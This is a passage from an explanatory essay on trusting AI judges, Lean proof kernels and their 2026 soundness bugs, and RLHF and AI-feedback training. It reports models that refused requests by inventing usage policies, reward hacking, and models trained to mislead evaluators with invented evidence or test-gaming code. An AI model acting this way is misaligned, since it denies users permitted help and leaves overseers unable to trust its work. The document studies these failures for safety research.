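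Cooper and colleagues then compared models with and without extended reasoning, a skill that developers train largely on mathematics and code. They measured how often a model put two critiques in the wrong order, giving more weight to bigger mistakes. Random scores had an error of 0.173. With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.1's error fell from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. The differences for other models were also generally small. Their best guess was that training on checkable problems does not generalise to this kind of judgment. Still, generally more capable models tended to do better, so the two abilities are somewhat related.

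That guess may already be out of date. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, reasoning reduced the error of the newer Claude Opus 4.8 from 0.065 to 0.050, and that of the smaller Qwen 3.6-27B from 0.108 to 0.100. Training Qwen directly on expert ratings helped it much more. In one test, training on only 262 rated critiques cut its error on new ones from 0.111 to 0.053. Before training, Qwen scored 29 percent of the worthless AI-written critiques and 10 percent of the worthless human-written ones at 0.9 or higher. After the main training run, it scored none of them that high.

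A few hundred ratings of the right kind may therefore help more than a large amount of practice on checkable tasks. However, one expert, Emery Cooper, rated almost every critique in the original dataset, so a lower error partly means closer agreement with her.

Even a test on the right kind of task can mislead if the judge is then used for a different job. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small judges to imitate a stronger AI model. Judges that reasoned before scoring and judges that did not ended up much closer to each other in their agreement with that model. But they had very different effects when used to train other models. Models trained with the non-reasoning judges learned to get high scores from those judges, while their scores from the stronger model fell.

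Models trained with the reasoning judges also got high scores from the stronger model, but often by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that forbade it, and then declaring the refusal appropriate. With this strategy, a small Llama model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90 percent of creative-writing comparisons judged by another AI, GPT-4.1.

The tax company can therefore use calculation questions to reject a bad judge, but not to approve one for letters about estates. Its advisers can assess those letters, so they can label some and measure directly how much of the judge's accuracy on calculations carries over.

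Bowkis and colleagues at AISI focus on fuzzy tasks that experts judge badly, such as deciding whether a body of research shows that an advanced AI system is safe. Transfer to these tasks can't be measured directly if nobody can score them. They also reject a common argument for optimism, that models trained heavily on checkable tasks already write well. People can judge writing fairly reliably, so developers could have trained that skill directly with human feedback.

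They suggest using substitute tasks to test whether a judge's reliability carries over to questions without known answers. One substitute is a task that experts can judge but non-experts cannot, with the non-experts standing in for today's experts. Another is a research question that someone has answered since the model's training data ended. Both provide a known answer to compare with, but because people have been able to settle them, good results would not establish that a judge can be trusted on questions nobody has settled.

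## Small proof checkers as an end point

A substitute task is useful only because someone already knows the answer. A formal proof can settle a question whose answer nobody knew, because a program can check every step without information about where the proof came from. People write formal proofs in a proof assistant, which is a programming language for mathematics with a checker attached. Many mathematicians now use Lean, a proof assistant.

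AI has greatly reduced the time needed to produce these proofs. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, uses a rule of thumb that a person needs 40 hours to formalise one page of an undergraduate textbook, and assumes that a page of a research paper takes 20 times as long. At that rate, OpenAI's 166-page paper on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, would have taken 132,800 hours. OpenAI verified it in Lean in 17 hours. Lance Fortnow's blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that Anthropic formalised the whole of Fermat's Last Theorem in September to little notice, and that mathematicians now use Lean to claim theorems before they have written proofs that people can follow. Other mathematicians may then have no readable proof to check, so they depend on the checker.

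### Searching and checking

Finding the two prime factors of a 250-digit number can take years of computing, but multiplying them to check the answer takes a fraction of a second. Proofs are similar, in that the search for one may involve guesses, huge libraries and an AI model that nobody trusts, but none of this matters if a separate program can check the finished proof.

This idea is known as the de Bruijn criterion, after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, who began building a language for formal proofs in the 1960s. A proof assistant meets the criterion if it produces complete proofs that a small, independent program can check. The part of a proof assistant that does this checking is called its proof kernel, and whether the system accepts a proof depends only on this kernel.

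Robin Milner's group at Edinburgh achieved a similar result in a different way in the 1970s, with a system called LCF. Its theorems are values of a special type, and only a few functions in the kernel, each applying one rule of logic, can create them. Other code can be long and have bugs, but it has to call those functions to obtain a theorem. An LCF system need not store the proof, so outsiders may have to rerun the code to check a proof. A system that meets the de Bruijn criterion produces a proof object that anyone can re-check with a different program.

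Lean stores its proofs. According to *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026), Lean's kernel has about 5,000 lines of code, while the proof-writing tools and mathematical library around it have millions. HOL Light, a proof assistant in the LCF tradition, has a kernel of about 500 lines.

### What a kernel does with a tiny proof

Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, uses the statement that 3 is odd as an example (de Moura, in *Lean*). A number *n* is odd if there is a natural number *k* such that *n* = 2*k* + 1. A proof that 3 is odd therefore has two parts, a value for *k* and evidence that the equation holds for it. Suppose the proof offers *k* = 1. The kernel does roughly the following:

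1. It replaces "3 is odd" with the definition, so the proof must supply a natural number *k* and evidence that 3 = 2*k* + 1.
2. It checks that 1 is a natural number.
3. It puts 1 in place of *k*, which leaves 3 = 2 × 1 + 1.
4. It calculates the right-hand side and checks that the evidence establishes 3 = 3.

If the proof had used *k* = 2, the last step would have required evidence that 3 = 5, and the kernel would have rejected the proof. The kernel checks *k* = 1 the same way whether a person, a search program or an AI model came up with it.

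*From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) explains that in Lean a statement is a type and a proof is an object of that type. Checking a proof therefore means checking that the object has that type. The same procedure works for general statements. A proof that the square of every odd number is odd takes *n* = 2*k* + 1 and gives 2*k*² + 2*k* as the new value of *k*, because (2*k* + 1)² = 2(2*k*² + 2*k*) + 1. A research proof has far more steps, but the kernel checks them in the same mechanical way.

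*Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) points out that the kernel only checks that the conclusion follows from the stated hypotheses, definitions and axioms, not whether those hypotheses are true of anything.

### Lean's ladder of checks

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead the reader or exploit a bug. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This precaution is sensible even if no intent to deceive is involved, because a system trained to get proofs accepted may exploit a flaw in the checker instead of finding a proof, just as coding models sometimes pass a test without doing the task.

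The manual describes four checks of increasing strength:

| Check | What it does | What it guards against | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue double check marks in the editor | Show that the kernel accepted a proof of the theorem | An unfinished proof, honest bugs in the proof-writing tools | Gaps in earlier theorems that the proof uses |
| List of axioms | Shows every assumption behind the theorem, direct or indirect | Those hidden gaps, and extra assumptions | Code that adds a theorem without sending it to the kernel |
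| Re-checking with lean4checker | Runs the stored proofs through the kernel again | That kind of code, and some bugs in how Lean manages the kernel | Deliberately corrupted files, or code that changes what a statement means |
| comparator | Compares the theorem with a trusted copy and checks the proof away from the submitted code | Malicious proofs, and bugs in some of the kernels used | A wrong statement, a flaw shared by every kernel, or a flaw in comparator itself |

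The list of axioms is useful because Lean allows a mathematician to write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. A later theorem that depends on the missing proof can still get its blue marks, but "sorry" will appear in its list of axioms. The list for a complete proof should contain at most Lean's three standard axioms.

With comparator, someone writes the theorem in a challenge file and leaves the proof blank. The solver submits a file with the proof filled in. The tool builds the submission in a sandbox (a sealed-off environment), exports the proof, and checks it outside the sandbox, where the solver's code cannot interfere. It confirms that the theorem and all the definitions it depends on match the challenge exactly, that the proof uses only the permitted axioms, and that every selected kernel accepts the proof. A reader needs to examine only the challenge file and whatever it imports,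 however long the solver's file is.

The weakest check failed publicly in September 2026. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits showed a nonsensical proof of the theorem with blue check marks beside it. The cause was a bug outside Lean's kernel, in how Lean handles pieces of text. The company found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to test a new code review method.

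### The kernel bugs of 2026

A bug in the kernel itself is more serious. A soundness bug lets a kernel accept a proof of a contradiction, and any statement follows from a contradiction. AI models have become good at finding such bugs. In March 2026, Stérin's team used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for contradictions in Lean, the proof assistant Rocq and independent checkers.

On July 22, Lean's developers released a fix for a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), exploiting the bug required running malicious code in the same process as the kernel, and such code could already make Lean accept a bad proof in simpler ways. The bug did not affect comparator, which keeps such code separate from the kernel. Mulligan (2023), in *All watched over by machines of loving grace*, had compared proof kernels with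 operating system kernels, which also have to stay isolated from untrusted software.

Three days later, Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, which contained no "sorry", and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language.

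The disproof was invalid. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, in which skybrian excerpts the Lean developers' account, traces the error to two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel and the old nanoda each left out a check, but in different places. The kernel never inspected one part of the proof, and that part contained something the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers had a fix ready an hour later and released it the same day. In their release note, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), they acknowledged that the bug could get past comparator.

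The disproof exploited a nanoda bug that someone had just reported. Kumar thinks this was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the model had seen the report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that models strong enough to find the Lean bug had only recently become available.

Lean's developers concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, because it took two separate bugs to defeat it, but that users need current versions of both programs. They promised more testing and more independent checkers. Their next major release came out on August 10, and its notes, *Lean 4.33.0* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026), list twelve changes to make the kernel sounder or more robust. Five fixed soundness problems, including the two from July, and a sixth fixed a possible one. Two of the five problems could have got past comparator if it relied only on Lean's own kernel.

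Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of the proof assistant Isabelle, asked a more basic question in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* He acknowledged that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too. But the July bug was in code for a complicated kind of definition that Lean's kernel handles directly. HOL Light builds such definitions outside its kernel, from simpler steps that the kernel checks. A mistake in that outside code might stop someone from proving a theorem, but it could not let anyone prove a false one. Spelling everything out in simple steps can make stored proofs enormous, which is a disadvantage for Lean's users, who want to store and re-check proofs.

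The false disproof did little harm, partly because it concerned a famous conjecture and was bound to attract experts. An invalid proof of an obscure lemma that everyone already believed might have gone unnoticed for much longer. But once someone has found and fixed a kernel bug, anyone can recheck old proofs with the corrected version and see which fail.

### Several kernels, and kernels with proofs

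Running several kernels, like using a panel of judges, gives less protection if their errors are correlated. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test of proof checkers, had 36 entries in late November 2026, many of them variants of one another. Lean's official kernel rejected all 97 invalid proofs and accepted all 150 valid ones. Nine entries accepted at least one invalid proof, and six of them accepted the same one.

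The checker lean4lean shows how hard it is to judge from the outside whether a checker is independent. Lean's manual describes it as independently developed, but the project's own description, in Reservoir's *Lean-for-Lean*, says that it derives directly from the official kernel and probably shares some of its bugs. In July it turned out to share the bug behind the Collatz disproof.

Even independent kernels protect less against a deliberate search for bugs than against accidents. If two kernels each wrongly accepted one random faulty proof in a thousand, and their mistakes were independent, both would accept only one in a million. But an AI model searching for bugs does not submit faulty proofs at random. It can look for one bug in each kernel and then write a proof that exploits both, so each additional kernel gives it one more bug to find rather than making a false acceptance a thousand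 times less likely.

Another remedy is to prove that the kernel is correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reported a proof for parts of a kernel, and the work exposed one soundness bug. The patent paper cites this project as a reason to trust Lean's kernel, but lean4lean is a different program, and the manual still describes lean4lean as only partially verified. The manual now also lists two verified kernels, con-leche and con-ron, among the five that come with Lean. As recently as June, The Lean Language Reference said that comparator supported only the official kernel and nanoda.

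Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, proved in 1931, shows that a consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. So a proof in Lean can show that a kernel follows Lean's rules, but not that the rules never lead to a contradiction. Mathematicians can prove the rules consistent in a stronger system, but that system's consistency is then open to the same question. Even if Lean could prove its own consistency, the proof would be as worthless as a man's word that he is honest, in Reid's example, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own consistency.

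Benjamin Werner and Mario Carneiro have shown that Lean's rules are consistent if and only if standard set theory is consistent when combined with an assumption about very large infinite sets. Trusting the rules therefore requires trusting that this combination is consistent. Set theorists have worked with the assumption for decades without finding a contradiction, which is good evidence of consistency but not a proof.

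### Below the checker

A kernel's source code must be compiled before it can run, and the compiler may be faulty or deliberately altered. Ken Thompson explained the danger in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He described a compiler that inserts a secret password when it compiles the login program. When it compiles a new version of itself, it inserts the code for both of these tricks, so they persist even after programmers delete every trace of them from the compiler's source code. A compiler altered in a similar way could turn a flawless proof kernel into a program that accepts a particular false theorem, and nobody would find the reason by reading the kernel's source.

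David Wheeler's defence, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler from an unrelated source:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler.
2. Use the resulting program to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the output, bit by bit, with the suspect compiler.

The program from step 1 will look different from the suspect because another compiler produced it. But if both faithfully follow the source code, they behave the same way, so they should produce identical output when they compile that source code. If the outputs differ, something is wrong, provided that compiling always gives the same output for the same input. If they match, the suspect corresponds to its source, unless the second compiler contains the same trick. The second compiler doesn't otherwise need to be good or even fully trustworthy.

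People who build verified software have the same problem with ordinary compiler bugs. The operating-system kernel seL4 has a machine-checked proof that its C code does what its specification requires. Heiser (2026) notes that users must still trust the compiler, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and may interpret C differently from the proof. For some processors, the seL4 team therefore extended the proof to the machine code, as *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* describes. Users of those versions no longer have to trust the compiler, but they still have to trust the processor.

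*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an experiment that suggests how much risk remains in the lower layers. Claude used more than 105 million test runs to look for bugs in lean-zip, a file-compression program that AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. It found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the underlying software that every compiled Lean program relies on. A kernel written in Lean also relies on that runtime, even if someone has proved the kernel correct.

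For most purposes these risks are small. To matter, a compiler bug would have to make the kernel accept an invalid proof without causing obvious failures elsewhere. Running kernels written in different languages on different machines reduces the risk further. The Arena's entries include kernels in Rust, Haskell, COBOL and assembly language, which needs no ordinary compiler.

### Reading the statement

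The kernel can't check whether the theorem states what its author meant. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) gives the example of a proof assistant whose definition of integer multiplication doesn't represent multiplication. Theorems that use this definition could be valid but would not mean what readers assumed.

Suppose the tax company defines a client's refund in Lean as the tax paid minus the tax due, and uses natural numbers for both. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 300 − 500 is 0. The company could then prove that no client's refund is negative. The proof would pass every kernel in the Arena, but someone might wrongly take it to mean that no client owes money.

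A theorem can also be true because it covers no cases. "Every client who is both under 18 and over 65 pays no tax" is easy to prove because no such client exists. *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (2026), which verifies small programs for graphics chips, guards against this by pairing each correctness theorem with a second theorem showing that at least one concrete case meets the first one's conditions. The project has 34,034 lines of theorems and proofs but only 2,629 lines of definitions modelling how the chip behaves. A reader who trusts Lean's kernel can skip the proofs but still has to read the theorem statements and the definitions, because if the definitions misdescribe the chip, the theorems may not hold for the real one.

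The lean-zip project shows two ways that what has been proved can fall short of what people want. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte gives back the original. This property is important, but a program that left every file unchanged would have it too, so readers need to know what else the project proved. The proofs also did not cover the code that reads the structure of an archive file, where Claude found that a small file with a false size in its header could crash the program. This was not a kernel error, because nobody had stated a theorem about that code.

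An error in the formal statement matters more when the result is famous. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture together with a version in Lean. The conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are hard even to approximate. It states that a certain approximation problem is NP-hard, which means that a program can translate every problem in a large class into it within a reasonable time. If a formal version left out the time limit, the program could solve the original problem by brute force and output a ready-made example of the approximation problem with the same answer. The formal statement would then be easy to prove, and the kernel would correctly accept the proof, but the result would have almost no bearing on the conjecture. To rule out such an error, someone who understands the conjecture has to read the formal statement and trace its definitions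 back to ones that other people have already examined.

Naskręcki (2026), in *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, locates the danger in autoformalization, where an AI model translates ordinary mathematics into Lean. Asking another model whether the translation is faithful would put an AI judge back at the end of the chain. People can make the Lean statement easier to check by testing its definitions on cases they understand. Before trusting a theorem about odd numbers, for example, they can prove that the definition includes 3 and excludes 4. Such tests catch gross errors, but a definition that passes every easy test can still be wrong in the case that matters. It also helps if a person writes the challenge file before any proof exists, because the solver then cannot quietly replace the statement with an easier one.

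### Questions that have no formal statement

The tax company could use a proof checker for its calculations. Someone who knows the law would write the income tax rules as definitions in Lean, and an AI model would write a calculator and prove that it follows those rules for every possible income. This proof would be stronger than unit tests, which cover only the incomes someone thought to try. The company would still have to trust the translation of the law, and its chatbot would have to enter the right facts about each client.

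Most of what the company wants to know about its chatbot can't be written as a theorem. Nobody has a formal definition of a clear letter or of advice that suits a client's circumstances. If the company defined "helpful" as a score above 0.9 from its AI judge, a proof that an answer is helpful would show only that the judge gives it a score above 0.9.

In *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory*, a machine-learning model scores how well each part of a patent claim matches something else, and Lean then certifies conclusions that follow from those scores. The certificate rules out errors in the later steps, which is useful because they may be long and intricate. But if the model misreads the patent, its scores will be wrong, and Lean's kernel will still certify whatever follows from them.

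## Human preferences behind AI feedback in training

So far, the tax company has used its AI judge only to measure the chatbot. If it also trained the chatbot on the judge's verdicts, the judge's mistakes would do more harm. Suppose the judge scores long letters five points too high. This inflates the average in a report, but a few hundred human labels can correct it. If the company trains on those scores, the chatbot learns to write longer letters, and correcting the average won't shorten them. Anyone who trains on AI verdicts therefore needs to know where they come from, and they can usually be traced to people who compared two answers and picked one.

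### How comparisons become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a chatbot on such choices in three steps:

1. The chatbot writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. Developers typically collect tens of thousands of these choices.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a number that predicts the choices.
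3. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the numbers to the choices. If answers A and B have rewards *r*_A and *r*_B, then

**P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*_B − *r*_A))**

Only the gap between the rewards matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing.

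Suppose ten people compare two letters about a home-office deduction, and eight prefer a confident but wrong letter to a hesitant but correct one. The reward model fits these choices best when it gives the wrong letter a 0.8 probability of being preferred, which requires scoring it ln 4, or about 1.39, higher than the correct one. The fit depends only on people's choices, so the scores would be the same if the confident letter were correct.

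In the third step, developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original chatbot. If the penalty has weight β, the ideal result of training is to multiply each answer's original probability by exp(*r*/β) and rescale the results to add up to 1. Suppose the chatbot originally wrote the wrong letter 20 percent of the time and the right one 80 percent:

| Weight of the penalty (β) | Chance of the wrong letter after training |
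|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 98% |

With a weak penalty, a preference that eight people in ten shared becomes something the chatbot does almost every time.

### Replacing some of the labels with principles

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) described in *Constitutional AI* how Anthropic replaced part of this human feedback. They wanted to train an assistant to decline harmful requests without having people label which answers were harmful. They wrote 16 short principles, which they called a constitution, and trained the assistant in two stages.

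The researchers began with a model trained with RLHF to be helpful, and gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. When a prompt asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. The researchers had the model criticise its answer under one of the principles and rewrite it. The rewritten answer warned that the hack would invade the neighbour's privacy. They repeated this four times for each prompt, drawing principles at random, and trained a fresh model to imitate the rewritten answers along with ordinary helpful ones.

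In the second stage, the model fine-tuned in the first stage wrote two answers to each prompt, and a feedback model chose the less harmful one according to a randomly selected principle. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and used its scores as the reward for reinforcement learning, as in RLHF. This method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

The paper's abstract describes the list of principles as the only human oversight. The rest of the paper makes clear that people contributed at several other points:

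| Where human judgment entered | What people supplied |
|---|---|
| Principles | 16, which the researchers chose in what they call an ad hoc way |
| Prompts | 42,496 attempts to provoke harm and 135,296 requests for help |
| Feedback model | Hand-written examples of the task, and earlier RLHF training in the version that reasoned before choosing |
| Comparisons for the reward model | 135,296 on helpfulness, mixed with 182,831 AI comparisons on harmlessness |
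| Final tests | 18,409 comparisons by crowd workers |

People made 43 percent of the comparisons used to train the reward model. Their preferences had also shaped the helpful model that wrote and criticised the first answers.

In the final tests, crowd workers found the new assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. But the comparison was not entirely fair, because the labels and the tests followed different standards. The workers who supplied those labels had rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that", while Bai and colleagues told workers in the final tests to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one.

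Too much training on AI feedback also made the assistant harsh, or led it to add the same comforting phrases to most of its replies to provocative prompts. The researchers rewrote some of the principles to discourage overreaction, and this seemed to help.

### AI labels against human labels in 2023

Bai and colleagues did not test AI and human labels on the same task under the same conditions. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, did. They took pairs of answers that people had already compared, had Google's PaLM 2 Large compare them too, and trained one reward model on each set of labels. They then used each reward model to train a much smaller version of PaLM 2. The baseline was a model that had only learned to imitate examples. People who compared the results preferred the first system in each row this often:

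| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful conversation |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback against baseline | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback against baseline | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 50% | 52% |

None of the differences between AI and human feedback was statistically significant. On a separate test of harmlessness, people rated 88 percent of answers harmless from the model trained with AI feedback, 76 percent from the one trained with human feedback and 64 percent from the baseline. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Combining the two kinds of label did not improve on human labels alone.

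This experiment also relied on human judgment. Lee and colleagues chose the AI labeller's instructions by testing which ones best reproduced human choices, and people judged the final results. The experiment is good evidence that a model can replace crowd workers on tasks where someone has already measured how often it agrees with them.

They also tried leaving out the reward model and having a language model score each answer directly during training. A reward model learns from the original chatbot's answers, so it can become less accurate as the chatbot changes. Direct scoring avoids this problem, and people preferred the result to the baseline 74 percent of the time for summaries and 66 percent for conversation. In the conversation test, the scoring model was the same one that training started from, so the model had improved by grading itself.

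### Constitutions, rubrics and self-grading today

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, most of the alignment training for the Claude 4 models in 2025 still relied on human feedback, using ordinary RLHF data from chats. Anthropic has since added to the training documents about Claude's constitution, stories about AI systems that behave well, and answers that explain the reasons for a decision.

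The constitution has grown from 16 short principles into a detailed description of character. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that the document plays a crucial role in training. Its listed authors include several Claude models, so an auditor tracing the training back to its principles would have to record both people and AI as their source.

Developers give few details about the human data they still use in training. OpenAI lists information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate" among the training data for GPT-5.6 Sol, but does not distinguish human verdicts from other material. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 still has a section on crowd workers.

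Many researchers now break the judge's task into a rubric, a list of criteria that each answer should meet. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had models write 7 to 20 criteria for each question. In one version of their method, a judge checks each criterion separately, and the reward is

**sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of all the weights**

With their weights, a rubric for the tax company might look like this:

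| Criterion | Weight | Letter 1 | Letter 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the right deduction | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Gives the deadline | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Avoids promising a refund | 0.9 | Met | Met |
| Mentions the form to use | 0.3 | Met | Met |
| **Reward** | | **0.76** | **0.66** |

The second letter is about the wrong deduction but scores only 0.10 lower than the first. Gunjal and colleagues acknowledge that fixed weights can be brittle. They got better results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score.

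The researchers also compared rubrics written by physicians with rubrics written by an AI. A small model trained on the physicians' rubrics scored 34.8 percent on HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots. It scored 35.9 percent when trained on rubrics the AI wrote from a reference answer, and 32.0 percent when the AI wrote them without one. AI can apparently write the rubrics if it has a good answer to work from. But GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the main tests, so part of any gain could come from learning what GPT-4o-mini scores highly.

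*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) combines the two approaches by turning Claude's constitution into separately scored criteria. It treats excessive harshness and excessive softness as two faults instead of opposite ends of one scale. AI feedback sets the initial weights, and a developer can then change any of them. This makes the human decisions in the reward easier to see, since a person who disagrees with a weight can point to it.

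Models also grade their own answers. Anthropic has described character training in which Claude writes questions relevant to a trait, answers each one several times and ranks the answers by how well they fit the trait. *Position* (2026) states that such self-improvement assumes a good answer is easier to recognise than to produce. That is plausible for a polite refusal, but less so for a letter about an unusual estate, because a model that doesn't know the relevant rule will fail both to write a good letter and to recognise one.

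### Can AI feedback improve on its human sources?

Critics hold that AI feedback only spreads and amplifies a fixed stock of human judgment. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) locates that judgment in the principles given to the model and in its training text. Principles specific enough to be useful carry some of their designers' preferences. When a model decides whether a principle applies to an answer, it draws on how people used the relevant words in its training text.

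The principles may also be unreliable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people readily endorse abstract principles they have never thought about, and that wording may sway them. "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users" might get different levels of support, although the paper treats them as equivalent. If so, consulting people differently would produce a different constitution.

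*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) found that feedback from GPT-4 added little once a model had been trained to imitate GPT-4's answers. In some early successes of AI feedback, much of the apparent benefit may therefore have been knowledge transferred from a stronger model.

The other side holds that principles combined with reasoning can do better than noisy labellers. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) repeats a common summary, that human feedback has high noise and low bias while AI feedback has the reverse. This summary understates human bias. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites research in which human raters tended to prefer answers that matched a user's existing beliefs. A written principle against flattery could correct that tendency,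 whereas more labels from the same raters would reinforce it.

Anthropic has some evidence that including reasons in training examples helps reduce misbehaviour. In staged scenarios that tempted a model to misbehave, training on examples of good behaviour reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included deliberation about values and ethics, the rate fell to 3 percent. The model was trained by imitation rather than by reward, and the scenarios closely resembled the training examples, so the result supports explaining principles more than it supports using AI judges.

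Both sides are partly right, as the home-office example shows. If eight people in ten had preferred the correct letter, training with the weakest penalty would have reduced the wrong letter from 20 percent of answers to about 0.1 percent. The chatbot would have become far more reliable than any one of the people who trained it, because training followed the majority. But eight in ten preferred the wrong letter, so the same process made the chatbot wrong 98 percent of the time. An AI judge can similarly improve on noisy labels without new knowledge, but it needs information from another source to correct a mistake that most labellers share.

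In Bai and colleagues' work, that information came from the researchers. They saw that the old assistant was evasive and the new one was sometimes harsh, and wrote principles and test instructions accordingly. A few sentences then changed how a model labelled 182,831 comparisons. Applying a small amount of human judgment this widely is valuable when the judgment is good, but dangerous when nobody has checked it.

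### Training that makes mistakes persuasive

A reward model only approximates what its developers want. If training optimizes the reward model's score hard enough, the chatbot finds answers that score well for the wrong reasons, which researchers call reward hacking. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this effect using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises the result: as a chatbot moved further from its starting point, the score it was trained on kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

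People can notice many such failures by reading the answers, unless training makes wrong answers look right to them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested for this with 150 hours of human evaluation. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes each to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. For the story questions, the researchers tried a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena and another trained for the task. For programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests.

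| | Stories, general reward | Stories, specific reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% to 48.2% | 42.9% to 58.5% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | 46.7% to 70.2% | 41.0% to 65.1% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

*The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that training barely improved correctness, and that with the general reward, correctness fell by 1.8 points. After training, the model's invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments were more consistent. Its wrong programs were harder to read but passed the tests that evaluators wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed all the evaluators' tests but only 26.8 percent of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3 percent of the full set but often failed the evaluators' first test. Evaluators spent slightly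 longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become lazy.

Other researchers often cite this experiment as evidence of what ordinary RLHF does, but it had serious flaws. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that the training software had cut the stories short. GPT-4o judged that the remaining text was not enough to answer the question in about 86 to 88 percent of cases. The reward model never saw the story, so it could reward a plausible argument but had no way to check it. About a third of the programming problems were also cut off.

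They then repeated the story task with the general reward model, gave both models the full text, switched to a newer chatbot, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. In the original set-up it had stayed at around 50 percent, the same as guessing between two answers. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, the chatbot learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose.

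Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in real products trained on users' reactions. For example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering. Wen and colleagues replied that they had intentionally limited the evaluators' information, because real evaluators are also short of time and context.

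The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how often ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but it shows what can happen when neither the chatbot nor the source of its reward has access to the facts. The tax company would recreate those conditions if it asked people to choose the better of two letters without giving them the client's file.

AI judges have a similar weakness. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The known answers played no part in the reward, so the researchers could use them to track accuracy. The model's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell, while the reward continued to rise and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

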